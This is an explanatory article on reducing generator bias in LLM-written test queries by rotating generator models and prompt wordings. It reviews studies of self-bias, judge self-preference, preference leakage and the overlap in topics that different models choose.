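# Rotating models and prompt wordings to reduce generator bias in LLM-written test queries

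## What does it mean to rotate the models that write test queries?

Researchers and developers test large language models, the text-producing programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, by sending them inputs and scoring the replies. The inputs and the scoring rule together make up a benchmark. People once wrote most of these inputs, but language models now write many of them. This can be a problem because the model that writes a test may share habits, knowledge and gaps with some of the models being tested. One response is rotation, in which a benchmark builder divides the writing among several models, several sets of instructions, or both, so that no single writer shapes the whole test.

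### From a list of risks to a score

Suppose a builder wants to know whether assistants give dangerous advice about the home. The builder starts from a list of risks, one of which is unsafe electrical repair. Next comes the *generation prompt*, the instructions that tell a model what kind of query to write. Here it might ask for one short message from a homeowner who has a plausible plan and does not realise that the plan is unsafe. The builder sends both to a *generator*, the language model that does the writing, which returns something like this invented example:

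> The breaker for my kitchen trips whenever I run the kettle and the toaster together. My brother-in-law says to swap it for a bigger one. What size should I buy?

This message is a *test query*. It contains a trap, because a breaker's size has to match its wire, and a bigger breaker can let the wire overheat inside the wall. A person or a model then filters the queries, checking that each one fits the risk, sounds like something a user would send and does not repeat an earlier one. The queries that pass go to the *target models*, the models under test. A *judge*, also a person or a model, scores each reply, in this case on whether it steers the user away from the bigger breaker. Tests with right and wrong answers also need an answer key. Safety tests often give the judge a description of good and bad replies instead.

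*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) measured six behaviours that bear on whether an assistant leaves its users in charge of their own lives. For each behaviour, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidate queries. Each prompt combined hand-written instructions, three randomly drawn sample queries and one of 78 sentences of social context, such as a user choosing between two job offers. GPT-4.1 then scored the candidates for quality. A clustering step grouped the best 2,000 by similarity and kept the most central query from each group, leaving 500 for each behaviour. Another OpenAI model, o3, judged the replies of 25 target models by deducting points for listed faults. GPT-4.1, which had written and vetted the queries, was also one of the 25 targets.

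### Why builders hand over the writing

Language models can write test items quickly and cheaply. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* that when GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the items, each one cost half a cent and took 0.38 minutes. Across 21 target models, scores on their generated test of language understanding correlated at 0.969 with scores on MMLU-Pro, an established human-annotated benchmark. Anthropic's open-source tool Bloom writes and runs tests for a behaviour that a researcher describes. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) report in *Bloom* that four test suites covering 16 models took only a few days to design and generate.

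Benchmarks also become saturated over time, meaning the best models score so close together, near the highest score yet reached, that the benchmark no longer tells them apart. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. Older and smaller test sets were more saturated. Keeping test data private did not visibly reduce saturation, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. The paper recommends larger test sets and regular refreshing, both of which are easier when a model writes the queries. It is unclear whether model-written queries slow saturation, because the fully synthetic benchmarks in the sample showed little of it but were also young.

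Published test items also leak into training data, and a target that has seen an item may have memorized the answer. A newly written query has not had time to leak. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, describes evaluation frameworks that increasingly generate single-use test cases. Builders can also generate queries about their own subject. *YourBench* (2025) turns any collection of documents into a test, using several models to write the questions. Human reviewers judged about 85% of its questions valid, so pipelines need a filter to catch the invalid ones.

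### How the practice grew

In 2021 and 2022, models mostly assisted human test writers. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2025) places this work at the start of a progression towards fully autonomous test design. For safety and behaviour testing, the usual starting point is the set of model-written evaluations that Perez and colleagues published in 2022. They used a language model to generate many candidate tests, then chose which to keep using a numerical quality score. Sturgeon and colleagues based their procedure mainly on this work.

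In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) sorted 210 safety benchmarks by the kind of risk each could reveal. Only two revealed failures nobody had foreseen, and one of those was the set of evaluations by Perez and colleagues, an early use of this approach.

By the end of 2024, model-written test items were common but far from universal. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found that language models had generated at least some of the items in 31.2% of them. Of 102 safety datasets released in 2023 and 2024, *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) counted 21 that came entirely from language models. The most common writer was some version of GPT-3.5, so a good part of that work reflects the habits of a single *model family* (models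 from one developer or lineage, which tend to share data and training methods).

Those counts stop at 2024. Papers from October 2026 provide examples of single-generator testing in ordinary use, but not a rate. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026), a study of how behaviours emerge in language models, used Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to write one batch of ten queries for each behaviour and kept that batch throughout. *SOMA* (2026), a benchmark on understanding human movement in video, used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write questions and also tested it on them. Its builders recognised the conflict and, instead of rotating generators, restricted Gemini to fixed templates, took the answers from existing annotations, and dropped any question that Gemini and at least one other model could answer without seeing the video.

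### The two axes of rotation

A builder can rotate the generator, the generation prompt, or both. Changing the generator means sending the same request about electrical repairs to models from different developers. Changing the generation prompt means asking one model for queries from different users, such as the homeowner with a bad plan and then a landlord in a hurry who wants a yes or no. The landlord prompt might produce a query like "Tenant's breaker keeps tripping, fine to put in a 30 amp instead of the 15?" The risk is the same, but the user, the tone and the pressure on the target have changed.

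The choice of model and the wording of the prompt can both change the queries substantially. Gupta and colleagues had models write 100 political queries at a time and classified each query's slant. GPT-5's queries were largely neutral, while xAI's Grok 4 produced more Democratic-leaning ones than any other model they tried. Adding politically charged examples to the instructions pushed the queries towards both ends of the political spectrum. They tested only one topic, politics, but it is one where a slanted set of queries could easily mislead.

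For example, if 4 generators each write one query for each of 50 risk categories under each of 3 generation prompts, the set contains 50 × 4 × 3 = 600 queries. That gives 12 queries per category, 150 per generator and 200 per prompt. At half a cent per query, the set costs three dollars.

Crossing generators with prompts and categories is more useful than variety alone because it lets a builder compare a target's scores on each generator's 150 queries. All four generators have covered the same categories under the same prompts, so a gap too large for chance suggests that the generator affected the score. By contrast, *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) tests how models respond to people in emotional situations, using scenarios that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for four topics and GPT-5.4 wrote for the other three. If a target did worse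 on GPT-5.4's topics, the split alone would not show whether the topics or the generator had caused it. However, the 600-query design has only one query for each combination of generator, prompt and category, so an odd result for one combination may come from a single badly written query.

Real schemes are rarely this simple. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), for instance, mixes scenarios from Bloom, from an automated auditing tool called Petri, and from human writers.

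### Practices that look similar

Paraphrasing changes a query after it has been written. In *SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a method for removing a generator's advantage, several models write questions, and a model drawn at random from the same pool rewords each one without changing its meaning. Rewording changes the style of the kitchen query, but the query is still about a breaker because the first model has already chosen the subject. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) cautions that a second model may bring in its own biases. Other builders reword old benchmark items that may have leaked, which renews a test without giving it new subjects. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) surveys this use.

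Testing one query in several wordings is different from rotating generation prompts, which go to the generator and never reach the target. Testing several wordings of a query shows whether the target's reply depends on phrasing. Bean and colleagues recommend such variations because language models are sensitive to small changes in their input. If a builder gave each of the 600 queries three wordings, every target would receive 1,800 inputs, but they would still describe only 600 situations.

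A panel of judges only varies which models score the replies. Sturgeon and colleagues had four models judge the replies of 20 targets, and the rankings changed little between judges. Within each behaviour, the rank correlation between o3 and every other judge was at least 0.914. This is good evidence that the choice of judge had little effect on the order, but it is no evidence about the choice of generator, because every judge scored replies to queries written by GPT-4.1.

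Trying several models and keeping one is also not rotation, because the finished test still reflects the habits of a single model. *CuBEs* (2026), a set of culturally specific behaviour tests, compared seven models in the role of a simulated user and chose Gemini 3 Flash, which came close to the best score at the lowest cost. Such a comparison does guard against a poor writer, which is useful because a model that answers tests well may not write them well. *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and Lin, 2026) found a correlation of only about 0.37 between a model's skill at designing tests and its skill at taking them.

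### Fairness and coverage

Those habits are called *generator bias*, which means any systematic effect of the generator's identity on which queries exist or how targets score on them. Builders who rotate models want to reduce this bias for two reasons.

One is fairness between target models. A target should not gain or lose rank because of which model wrote the test. The obvious worry is *self-bias*, the part of generator bias that raises a model's score or rank on its own tests. Yuan, Li and colleagues measured this effect in mathematics and language understanding. In the 600-query design, a target that is also one of the four generators answers 150 of its own queries, instead of the 600 it would answer if it were the only generator. Writing the queries does not guarantee a high score, at least in safety testing. GPT-4.1 scored 3.5% on the HumanAgencyBench queries it wrote to check whether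 an assistant leaves important life decisions to the user. Without a version from another generator, though, nobody can tell whether its score would otherwise have been higher or lower.

The other reason to rotate models is *coverage*, the share of relevant topics, styles and failure types that a test set reaches. Safety benchmarks often have poor coverage. Yu and colleagues found that 170 of their 210 benchmarks tested only for known risks with predetermined triggers, and *SafetyFlow* (2025) reports heavy duplication across four existing safety sets. Rotation can vary the queries within each of the builder's 50 categories, but it can't add a missing category unless the models also help draw up the list.

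A test can do well on one aim and badly on the other. The HumanAgencyBench queries are varied by the benchmark's own measure, with an average similarity between two queries for the same behaviour of 0.020 to 0.048, where identical texts score 1. But one generator wrote them all, so their variety doesn't show that GPT-4.1 and related models had no advantage. Conversely, four unrelated generators asked about unsafe electrical repairs might all write about an oversized breaker. No target model would gain an advantage, but the test would miss overloaded extension leads and bathroom heaters.

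The two aims can also conflict. Suppose a builder notices the missing bathroom heater and adds a fifth generator that writes well about such cases. This improves coverage, but if the new generator is also one of the targets being ranked, it may have an advantage on the queries it wrote.

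## Do models score better on tests they wrote themselves?

On average, models score better on tests they wrote themselves, at least on the mathematics, language and translation tests where researchers have measured this. The advantage ranges from almost nothing to enough to rank a model first on its own test, and some models show none. None of these studies used a safety test, and whether the advantage would appear on one depends on what caused it in each study and whether that cause would also be present in a safety test.

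### The advantage in mathematics and language understanding

Comparing a model's raw scores on two tests doesn't reveal self-bias, because one test may simply be easier. In *SILENCER*, Yuan and colleagues dealt with this by comparing each model with a group of reference models that took the same test:

> relative performance = the model's score ÷ the average score of the reference models

They then defined self-bias as the difference between two of these ratios:

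> self-bias = relative performance on the model's own test − relative performance on a human-annotated test

Suppose a model gets 66% on a test it wrote, and the reference models average 60%. Its relative performance is 66/60, or 1.10. If it gets 50% on the human test and the reference models also average 50%, its relative performance is 1.00, so its self-bias is 1.10 − 1.00, or 0.10. All the models scored higher on the first test, and dividing by the reference average removes that difference.

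Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each wrote a mathematics test and a language understanding test, and all seven answered every test. The human-annotated benchmarks used for comparison were MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU-Pro. Self-bias averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models average 60%, this is about 6 and 3.5 percentage points, which could easily change the ranking of models with similar scores.

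The advantage appears with more than one method of writing tests. In later experiments with a larger pool of reference models, the same generation method gave average self-biases between 0.080 and 0.121 across mathematics, language understanding and commonsense reasoning. A simpler method called AttrPrompt gave averages between 0.109 and 0.143.

The figures for individual models are less reliable than the averages. Some models did better on the human tests than on most model-written ones, probably because the human tests had leaked into their training data. A statistical check for leakage flagged two of the seven models in mathematics and four in language understanding. Leakage inflates a model's human baseline, which makes its self-bias look smaller than it is. The averages are not affected because the seven models were also the reference group, so their relative performances on the human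 test must average exactly 1, however much of it leaked.

### Wrong answer keys explain most of it

Yuan and colleagues looked for three sources of the advantage. A model may understand questions better when they are in its own style, and it may choose topics it is good at. It may also put wrong answers in the key and then give the same wrong answers when it takes the test. They measured each source separately by letting the model do only part of the work.

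| Source | What the model contributed | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language style | New wording for human questions | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Question domain | Questions, with outside wording and answers | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong labels | An answer key for human questions | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Sum of the three | | 0.137 | 0.068 |
| Self-bias as measured | | 0.103 | 0.058 |

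The three parts add up to more than the measured self-bias, so they must overlap. Yuan and colleagues report that wrong labels contribute 67% in mathematics and 80% in language understanding, but these are shares of the parts' sum, not of the measured self-bias. The parts may overlap because a model makes more mistakes when it answers human questions than when it answers its own. The question-domain row also has a weakness, because OpenAI's o3-mini did the rewording and answering that the definition assigns to people, as human annotation would have cost too much.

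Wrong labels can raise a generator's score on its own test. Suppose a problem asks how many whole numbers lie between 0 and 12 inclusive, and the generator puts 12 in the key because it leaves out zero. If it makes the same mistake when it takes the test, it scores a point, while a target that correctly answers 13 is marked wrong. Such errors were common. When o3-mini checked the generated tests, it accepted only 87.7% of the answers in the keys.

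Yuan and colleagues also prove that self-marking inflates scores on average. For example, suppose model A answers yes to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time and model B does so 30% of the time. If A writes the key and then answers the question afresh, its two answers match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. For B, the probability is 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58, so the self-marking average is 0.70. If one model writes the key and the other answers, they match with probability 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.34. The average over all four pairings is 0.52. The proof shows that the self-marking average can never fall below the average over all pairings, though a single model may still do better on another model's key. A model can score well on its own key just by being consistent, whether or not its answers are correct.

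This limits how far the figures apply to safety tests. The query about the oversized breaker has no answer key, and neither does a test of whether a model refuses a harmful request. Such tests therefore lack the largest source of self-bias in *SILENCER*, at least in its original form. The remaining sources, style and domain, add up to 0.045 in mathematics and 0.014 in language understanding.

Even those smaller figures may not carry over from mathematics to safety tests, where a model's favourable domains would be those in which it recognises the danger rather than those in which it solves problems well. A generator that writes a trap about a breaker presumably knows how to avoid it, while another target may not. But GPT-4.1 scored low on some of its own HumanAgencyBench queries, which suggests that a model can fail on traps it wrote itself.

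In a safety test, a judge replaces the answer key, so bias can also enter through the judge. A version of the wrong-label problem could return if the generator also writes the description of a good reply. If the generator wrongly classifies a repair as safe, its description may favor target models that recommend that repair, including the generator itself.

### Translation, where there is no answer key

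Translation is a closer parallel to safety testing, because in both, many replies can be good and someone has to judge them. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, by Wenda Xu and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 as writers, translators and judges. For each language direction, each model wrote 200 texts, all three translated them, and the model that wrote the texts scored the translations.

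The main results cover translation into English from Kurdish and three languages with little online text: Bemba, Aymara and Luo. The table gives each model's average rank, where 1 is best. Each column is a benchmark that one model both wrote and judged.

| Translator | Gemini's benchmark | GPT-4.1's benchmark | Claude's benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
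| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

Every model came first on its own benchmark. Xu and colleagues define self-bias as a model's rank on its own benchmark minus its average rank on the other two models' benchmarks. Claude's is 1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782) ÷ 2 = −0.550. A negative number means that a model favours itself, which is the opposite of the sign convention in *SILENCER*.

Xu and colleagues ran two more versions to separate writing from judging. In one, the models wrote the texts and MetricX-QE, an independent program, scored the translations. In the other, people wrote the texts and the models judged the translations.

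| Model | Self-bias from writing only | From judging only | From doing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.124 | −0.302 | −0.261 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.239 | −0.443 | −0.294 |
| Claude Opus 4 | −0.093 | −0.303 | −0.550 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the bias from writing a test and the bias from judging it compound. The table only partly supports this. All three models favoured themselves more when they wrote and judged the test than when they only wrote it, but Gemini and GPT-4.1 favoured themselves most when they only judged. The judging-only version used different texts, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that writing the test made those two models' bias worse. Judging produced a larger bias than writing for all three models, so a builder who rotates generators but keeps a single judge that is also being tested may be reducing only the smaller bias.

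### Why writing the texts helps

In the main runs, each model wrote a reference translation along with each text, which seems to have steered the models towards texts they could translate. Gemini's translations of its own Bemba texts had an error score of 8.49 when it wrote only the texts, and 2.73 when it also had to supply a reference. If a builder asks a generator for a query and an ideal reply in one go, the generator might similarly drift towards queries it can handle.

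Even without references, all three models still favoured themselves on Bemba texts, by 0.253 to 0.763 of a rank. Xu and colleagues think repetition causes the remaining self-bias. Each model's texts, even on unrelated topics, resembled each other more than they resembled the other models' texts, although each prompt specified a different mix of topic, length and style.

Some of the repetition was a malfunction in which the model got stuck on the same words. This happened in about 22% of Gemini's texts, 6% of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's. One of Gemini's Aymara texts, about mobile phones, repeats a single word dozens of times, but Gemini translated it into a clean English sentence. On its own broken Bemba texts, Gemini kept the repetition in its English translation 81% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-4.1 and 95% for Claude. So some of Gemini's advantage came from test items that a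 reasonable filter would have removed.

Xu and colleagues tested the repetition theory by sorting each model's 200 texts by how much they resembled one another and comparing the 50 most repetitive with the 50 most varied. With MetricX-QE as judge, Gemini's self-bias shrank from −0.240 to −0.170 and GPT-4.1's from −0.296 to −0.195. Claude's went from −0.205 to +0.045, so its texts no longer gave it an advantage. Using varied texts helped less when the models did their own judging: Claude's self-bias shrank only from −0.685 to −0.600, and GPT-4.1's barely changed. More varied texts reduce the advantage a model gets from writing the test, but they do little to correct a biased judge.

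Self-bias is mostly weaker in languages that the models write well, as we would expect if repetition is the cause. When the models wrote English texts for translation into Bemba or Aymara, no self-bias, positive or negative, was larger than 0.15. When they wrote Bemba or Aymara texts for translation into English, Claude's self-bias was −0.62 for both languages.

Xu and colleagues also had the models write open-ended questions for chatbots and judge the replies, which is the closest their work comes to ordinary safety queries. In English, self-bias was close to zero for Gemini (−0.018) and Claude (+0.005), but −0.205 for GPT-4.1. In Bemba, it grew to −0.385 for Gemini and −0.180 for Claude, while GPT-4.1's barely changed, at −0.218. Poor command of the language therefore can't explain GPT-4.1's bias, and it must have favoured itself for some other reason. Because GPT-4.1 both wrote the questions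 and judged the replies, the experiment can't show which role was responsible.

Near-perfect scores can hide self-bias. In Chinese-to-English translation, every average was above 5.5 on a scale of 1 to 6, and each model still gave itself the highest score, but by less than a tenth of a point. Large differences in quality make self-bias harmless. When the same three models ranked three weaker open-weight models on Bemba, they all produced the same order. Self-bias matters most when the models being tested are similar in quality and their scores aren't near the maximum, which is common when builders compare leading models.

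### What ranking by peers can miss

*SILENCER* compares models with a human-annotated test. Xu and colleagues instead use the other two models' rankings as a stand-in for true quality, which can mislead in two ways.

First, a model that ranks itself highly may be right. If Claude really is the best translator from Aymara and the other two models underrate it, Claude's accurate ranking will look like self-bias.

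Second, each model's self-bias figure also depends on the bias in the other models' benchmarks. Suppose Claude, Gemini and GPT-4.1 translate equally well. Gemini's and GPT-4.1's benchmarks each rank their own maker first, which leaves Claude with an average rank of 2.5 on both. Claude's benchmark is fair and gives all three models an average rank of 2. Claude's measured self-bias is then 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, even though its own benchmark is unbiased.

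Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their measure captures relative self-preference, not distance from the truth. With MetricX-QE, the models no longer act as judges, but the baseline still comes from texts that their peers wrote. The results are good evidence that these benchmarks disagree in a way that favors the models that wrote them, but weaker evidence about how much each model contributes to that pattern.

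### Judges that prefer their own replies

Models that act as judges can show a related bias, *judge self-preference*, in which they score their own replies higher than others' that people consider equally good. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, found it when GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 judged summaries of news articles. The more accurately a model could pick out its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. Journalists had written the articles, so judge self-preference can occur without generator bias.

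Researchers still disagree about how strongly LLM judges prefer their own answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that a judge may pick its own wrong answer simply because the question is hard. To account for this, it checks whether the judge picks wrong answers from another model of similar ability just as often. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that an apparent self-preference disappeared after controlling for answer quality and excluding two judges that could barely tell good answers from bad.

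By contrast, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every medical judge model ranked its own answers higher than outside judges ranked them, and favored answers from other models in its family by about as much. Because each comparison uses the same answer, differences in answer quality are less likely to explain the gap. A single raw difference between "own" and "other" scores, whether from a judge or a generator, is not enough to establish bias.

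### Same requests, different writers

Scoring by fixed rules removes most of the judge's influence. *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses such rules for most of its benchmark, which tests how well models follow instructions over long conversations. For each turn, a program picks a topic and a set of constraints, such as a word limit or a forbidden word, and a generator turns them into a user message. GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.1 each wrote a third of the 150 conversations. Rules check nine of the twelve kinds of constraint, and GPT-4.1 judges the other three.

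The table shows robustness, the percentage of turns on which a target met every constraint, averaged over conversations. The targets are newer models from the same families as the generators, so any advantage here would come from sharing a family with the generator.

| Target | GPT-4.1's queries | Gemini 2.5 Flash's queries | DeepSeek-V3.1's queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 67.27 | 64.85 | 67.07 |
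| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 62.63 | 62.85 | 56.94 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.26 | 38.09 | 47.91 |

Each target scored highest on its own family's queries, but by less than one point over its next-best result. The pattern is clearer in the gaps between targets. GPT-5 beat Gemini 3.0 Pro by 10.1 points on DeepSeek's queries, by 4.6 on GPT-4.1's and by only 2.0 on Gemini's. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost about nine points when the queries came from Gemini, while Gemini 3.0 Pro lost nothing. The three targets ranked in the same order on every set of queries.

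This is suggestive, but chance could account for much of it. The conversations also differed in the style of the simulated user, which Jia and colleagues drew at random. Fifty conversations per generator is a small sample, and scores can shift as more conversations are added. GPT-5's overall score was 71.2 on a subset of 30 conversations and 66.4 on all 150. Conversation length showed the opposite pattern for Gemini 3.0 Pro, which kept conversations going longer on GPT-4.1's queries (18.0 turns) than on Gemini's (15.9).

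The generators in this benchmark controlled little beyond the wording, because the program had already chosen the topics and constraints. A small advantage for models from the generator's own family is therefore about what one would expect from the style figures in *SILENCER*. A safety generator that invents the whole situation could favour those models much more.

### Which models show the bias

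The results in *Efficacy of Synthetic Data as a Benchmark* (Maheshwari, Ivanov and El Haddad, 2024) don't support the paper's conclusion that smaller models favour their own data and larger ones do not. If that conclusion were true, a builder could avoid self-bias just by choosing a large generator.

They tested a larger and a smaller model from each of three families on six datasets, with tasks that involved working out what a user wants, finding names in a text and rating how similar two sentences are. Their measure, the *bias factor*, is based on how far a model scores above or below the average of all six models on a given dataset. It is the model's margin on its own data minus its average margin on data from the other five. A positive number means the model does better on its own data, and 0.01 is one percentage point where the score is a percentage.

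| Family | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-4o: +0.033 | GPT-4o mini: +0.019 |
| Mixtral | 8x22B: +0.016 | 8x7B: +0.061 |
| Llama 3 | 70B: −0.016 | 8B: −0.038 |

Only the Mixtral family fits the conclusion. In the GPT family, the larger model has the larger bias, as Maheshwari and colleagues note. Both Llama models did slightly worse on their own data. The paper gives the larger Llama's average as −0.095, but that is the sum of its six results, and their mean is −0.016. Using the correct mean reverses the comparison between the two Llama models, making the smaller one less biased towards its own data than the larger one.

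Some of these averages also depend heavily on a single dataset. The smaller Mixtral scored +0.223 on pairs of tweets, and without that dataset its average would be about +0.030, slightly below GPT-4o's. With two models per family and 200 examples per dataset, the safest reading is that self-bias varies by model and task, and that size doesn't predict it.

### Relatives that a builder may not know about

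Model families are a rough guide to which targets a generator might favour, because models from different developers can also be related through training data. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed in *Preference Leakage* that such a relationship affects judges. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each write replies to 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a small model, Mistral-7B, on each set. The two large models then judged both copies, and each favoured the copy trained on its own replies. On average, that copy's win rate under the related judge was 23.6% higher than its mean win rate across both judges.

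The effect fell to 8.9% when close relatives of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash did the judging, and to 2.8% with more distant relatives. A comparison between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 showed almost no effect. The effect was stronger on subjective questions such as writing than on mathematics, which is a concern for safety tests because assessing a reply to a risky request often involves subjective judgements about tone and emphasis.

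*Preference leakage* is a bias in the judge that comes from the target's training data. Unlike generator bias, it can occur on a test that people wrote, but it exposes a gap in the usual precautions. A builder can keep GPT-4o off the list of targets and still include a model that another company trained on GPT-4o's replies. Developers seldom publish whether they trained a model this way. In Li and colleagues' experiments, judges were no better than chance at recognising models trained on their own replies, although a small classifier trained for the purpose identified which of those models had written a reply 82% of the time. The experiments did not test whether such a model also does better on queries written by the model that supplied its training data.

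## How different are the questions that different models write?

Different models write in recognisably different styles, but their ideas overlap far more. This overlap matters because rotating models widens coverage only where they leave out different things. Most of the evidence comes from studies of models answering requests, and only a few studies look at questions that models wrote.

### The arithmetic of shared gaps

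Suppose a test should cover 100 topics, and each of three generators misses 30 of them. If the misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given topic is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, so the combined test misses 2.7 topics on average. If all three miss the same 30 topics, the combined test still misses 30. It misses none if any two of the generators have no missed topics in common.

Real generators probably share some gaps but not others. In a simple model, all generators miss a certain number of the same topics, and each misses the remaining topics independently. The table shows how many of the 100 topics the whole test would miss, on average, when each generator alone misses 30.

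| Topics beyond every generator | 1 generator | 2 generators | 3 generators | 6 generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 9.0 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 30 | 14.4 | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 30 | 21.3 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| 30 | 30 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |

In the second row, each generator misses 20 of the 90 topics it could have reached, or 22.2%. All three miss about one of those 90, plus the ten topics that none of them can reach, for a total of 11. A builder who assumed the generators' misses were independent would expect all three to miss only 2.7 topics, about a quarter of that total. Adding a second generator helps most. After the third, almost the only way to improve coverage is to reach the ten shared topics by some other method.

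A generator also covers more topics when it writes more queries, so three generators that write 200 queries each should be compared with one that writes 600, not 200.

### Recognisable styles

Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to identify which model wrote a text. They sent the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, trained the classifier on 10,000 answers from each and tested it on another 1,000. It was 97.1% accurate, compared with 20% for guessing. It was less accurate within one model family, at 59.8% for four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, compared with 25% for guessing.

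These differences extend beyond formatting. With four smaller open-weight models, the classifier's accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 93.0% when the prompts asked for one short paragraph, and to 91.4% when they asked for plain text. It stayed above 90% after another model had reworded or translated the answers, so the rewording step in *SILENCER* probably doesn't hide a query's origin completely. The classifier could barely distinguish between sampling methods used with a single model, with an accuracy of at most 60% where guessing gives 50%. Adding a second model will therefore change the style more than adjusting the sampling settings.

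A recognisable style is weak evidence of wider coverage, though. The five models all answered the same prompts, and a classifier can tell their answers apart by word choice alone, even if the answers make the same points. In Xu and colleagues' translation study, too, each model's texts were distinctive partly because of simple repetition. Two generators could describe the oversized breaker in clearly different styles and both leave out the bathroom heater.

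### What models choose to ask

*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (2026) gives more direct evidence about topic choice, because its prompts didn't name a topic. Each model family had its own tendencies, and Qwen models, for example, mostly produced multiple-choice exam questions. But mathematics and programming were among the five most common categories for every model. People building safety tests normally name the risk in the prompt, which should remove most of these differences in topic, but similar tendencies could still affect which examples of the risk a model produces.

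*Characterising LLM-Generated Competency Questions* (Alharbi, Tamma and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence. Competency questions are questions that designers write to specify what a structured store of knowledge must be able to answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1, Kimi K2 and two small Llama models each received the same five project descriptions, on subjects from museum collections to the treatment of depression, and a minimal prompt that asked for a set of questions without giving examples. The models wrote similar questions on narrow subjects but different ones on broad subjects. Alharbi and colleagues conclude that no single model captures everything a project needs, and they recommend combining several models and having people refine the result.

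This supports rotation, but the sets were small, with 8 to 35 questions each. Two sets of that size would differ somewhat even if the same model had written both. Attributing the difference to the models would require showing that it is larger than the difference between repeated sets from one model.

*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) found the opposite pattern in mathematics problems for students. The paper sorts problems by what the student has to do. Two types, "compute" and "construct", accounted for about 96% of the problems that six models wrote. Problems that ask students to analyse worked reasoning made up less than 1%, as did problems that ask them to connect two representations of the same idea. If the six models contributed equally and one of them wrote all the analysis problems, those would still be less than 6% of its output. Rotating among these models would therefore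 leave much the same gap as using any one of them. A prompt that asked for analysis problems by name might fill it.

Models also write similar wrong options for multiple-choice questions. *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) gave each model a question and its correct answer and asked for plausible wrong answers. The models' options resembled one another and mostly differed from the human-written ones, and the Qwen models' options were the most alike. The task leaves little room for variety, because some questions have only a few believable wrong answers. A second generator can add less when the builder fixes more of the task in advance.

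### Opposite failures on the same templates

Sometimes two generators handle the same request badly in opposite ways, so each supplies what the other lacks. In *LLM-Generated Counterfactual Stress Scenarios for Portfolio Risk Simulation via Hybrid Prompt-RAG Pipeline*, Soleimani (2025) had two models invent economic crises for testing investment portfolios. The current version of the study uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, which Soleimani ran in August 2026, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024. Both received the same 840 requests, covering every combination of 30 templates, seven countries and four sets of background material. Each template described a contained, severe or systemic crisis and gave a range for how far economic growth should fall short of the official forecast.

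| | GPT-5.6-luna | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Usable scenarios, out of 840 | 838 | 744 |
| Average growth shortfall (percentage points) | 3.85 | 3.84 |
| Standard deviation, contained crises | 0.25 | 1.76 |
| Standard deviation, severe crises | 0.49 | 1.99 |
| Standard deviation, systemic crises | 0.58 | 2.91 |
| Scenarios with contradictory figures | 0% | 89.5% |

The average shortfalls are practically identical, but they hide a large difference in spread. GPT-5.6-luna stayed close to the middle of each range, despite instructions in the templates not to, and left the ends thinly covered. Llama's scenarios were four to seven times as spread out, but Llama often failed to use the forecasts in its prompt consistently. In 89.5% of its scenarios, the change it stated in growth, inflation or interest rates differed by more than half a percentage point from the change implied by its own figures.

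Some of Llama's variety is therefore error. An unusual scenario widens coverage only if it makes sense, and a generator of safety queries could fail in the same way by inventing electrical faults that can't happen. Soleimani points out that someone reading the scenarios wouldn't see either model's flaw. Automated checks on the figures caught both.

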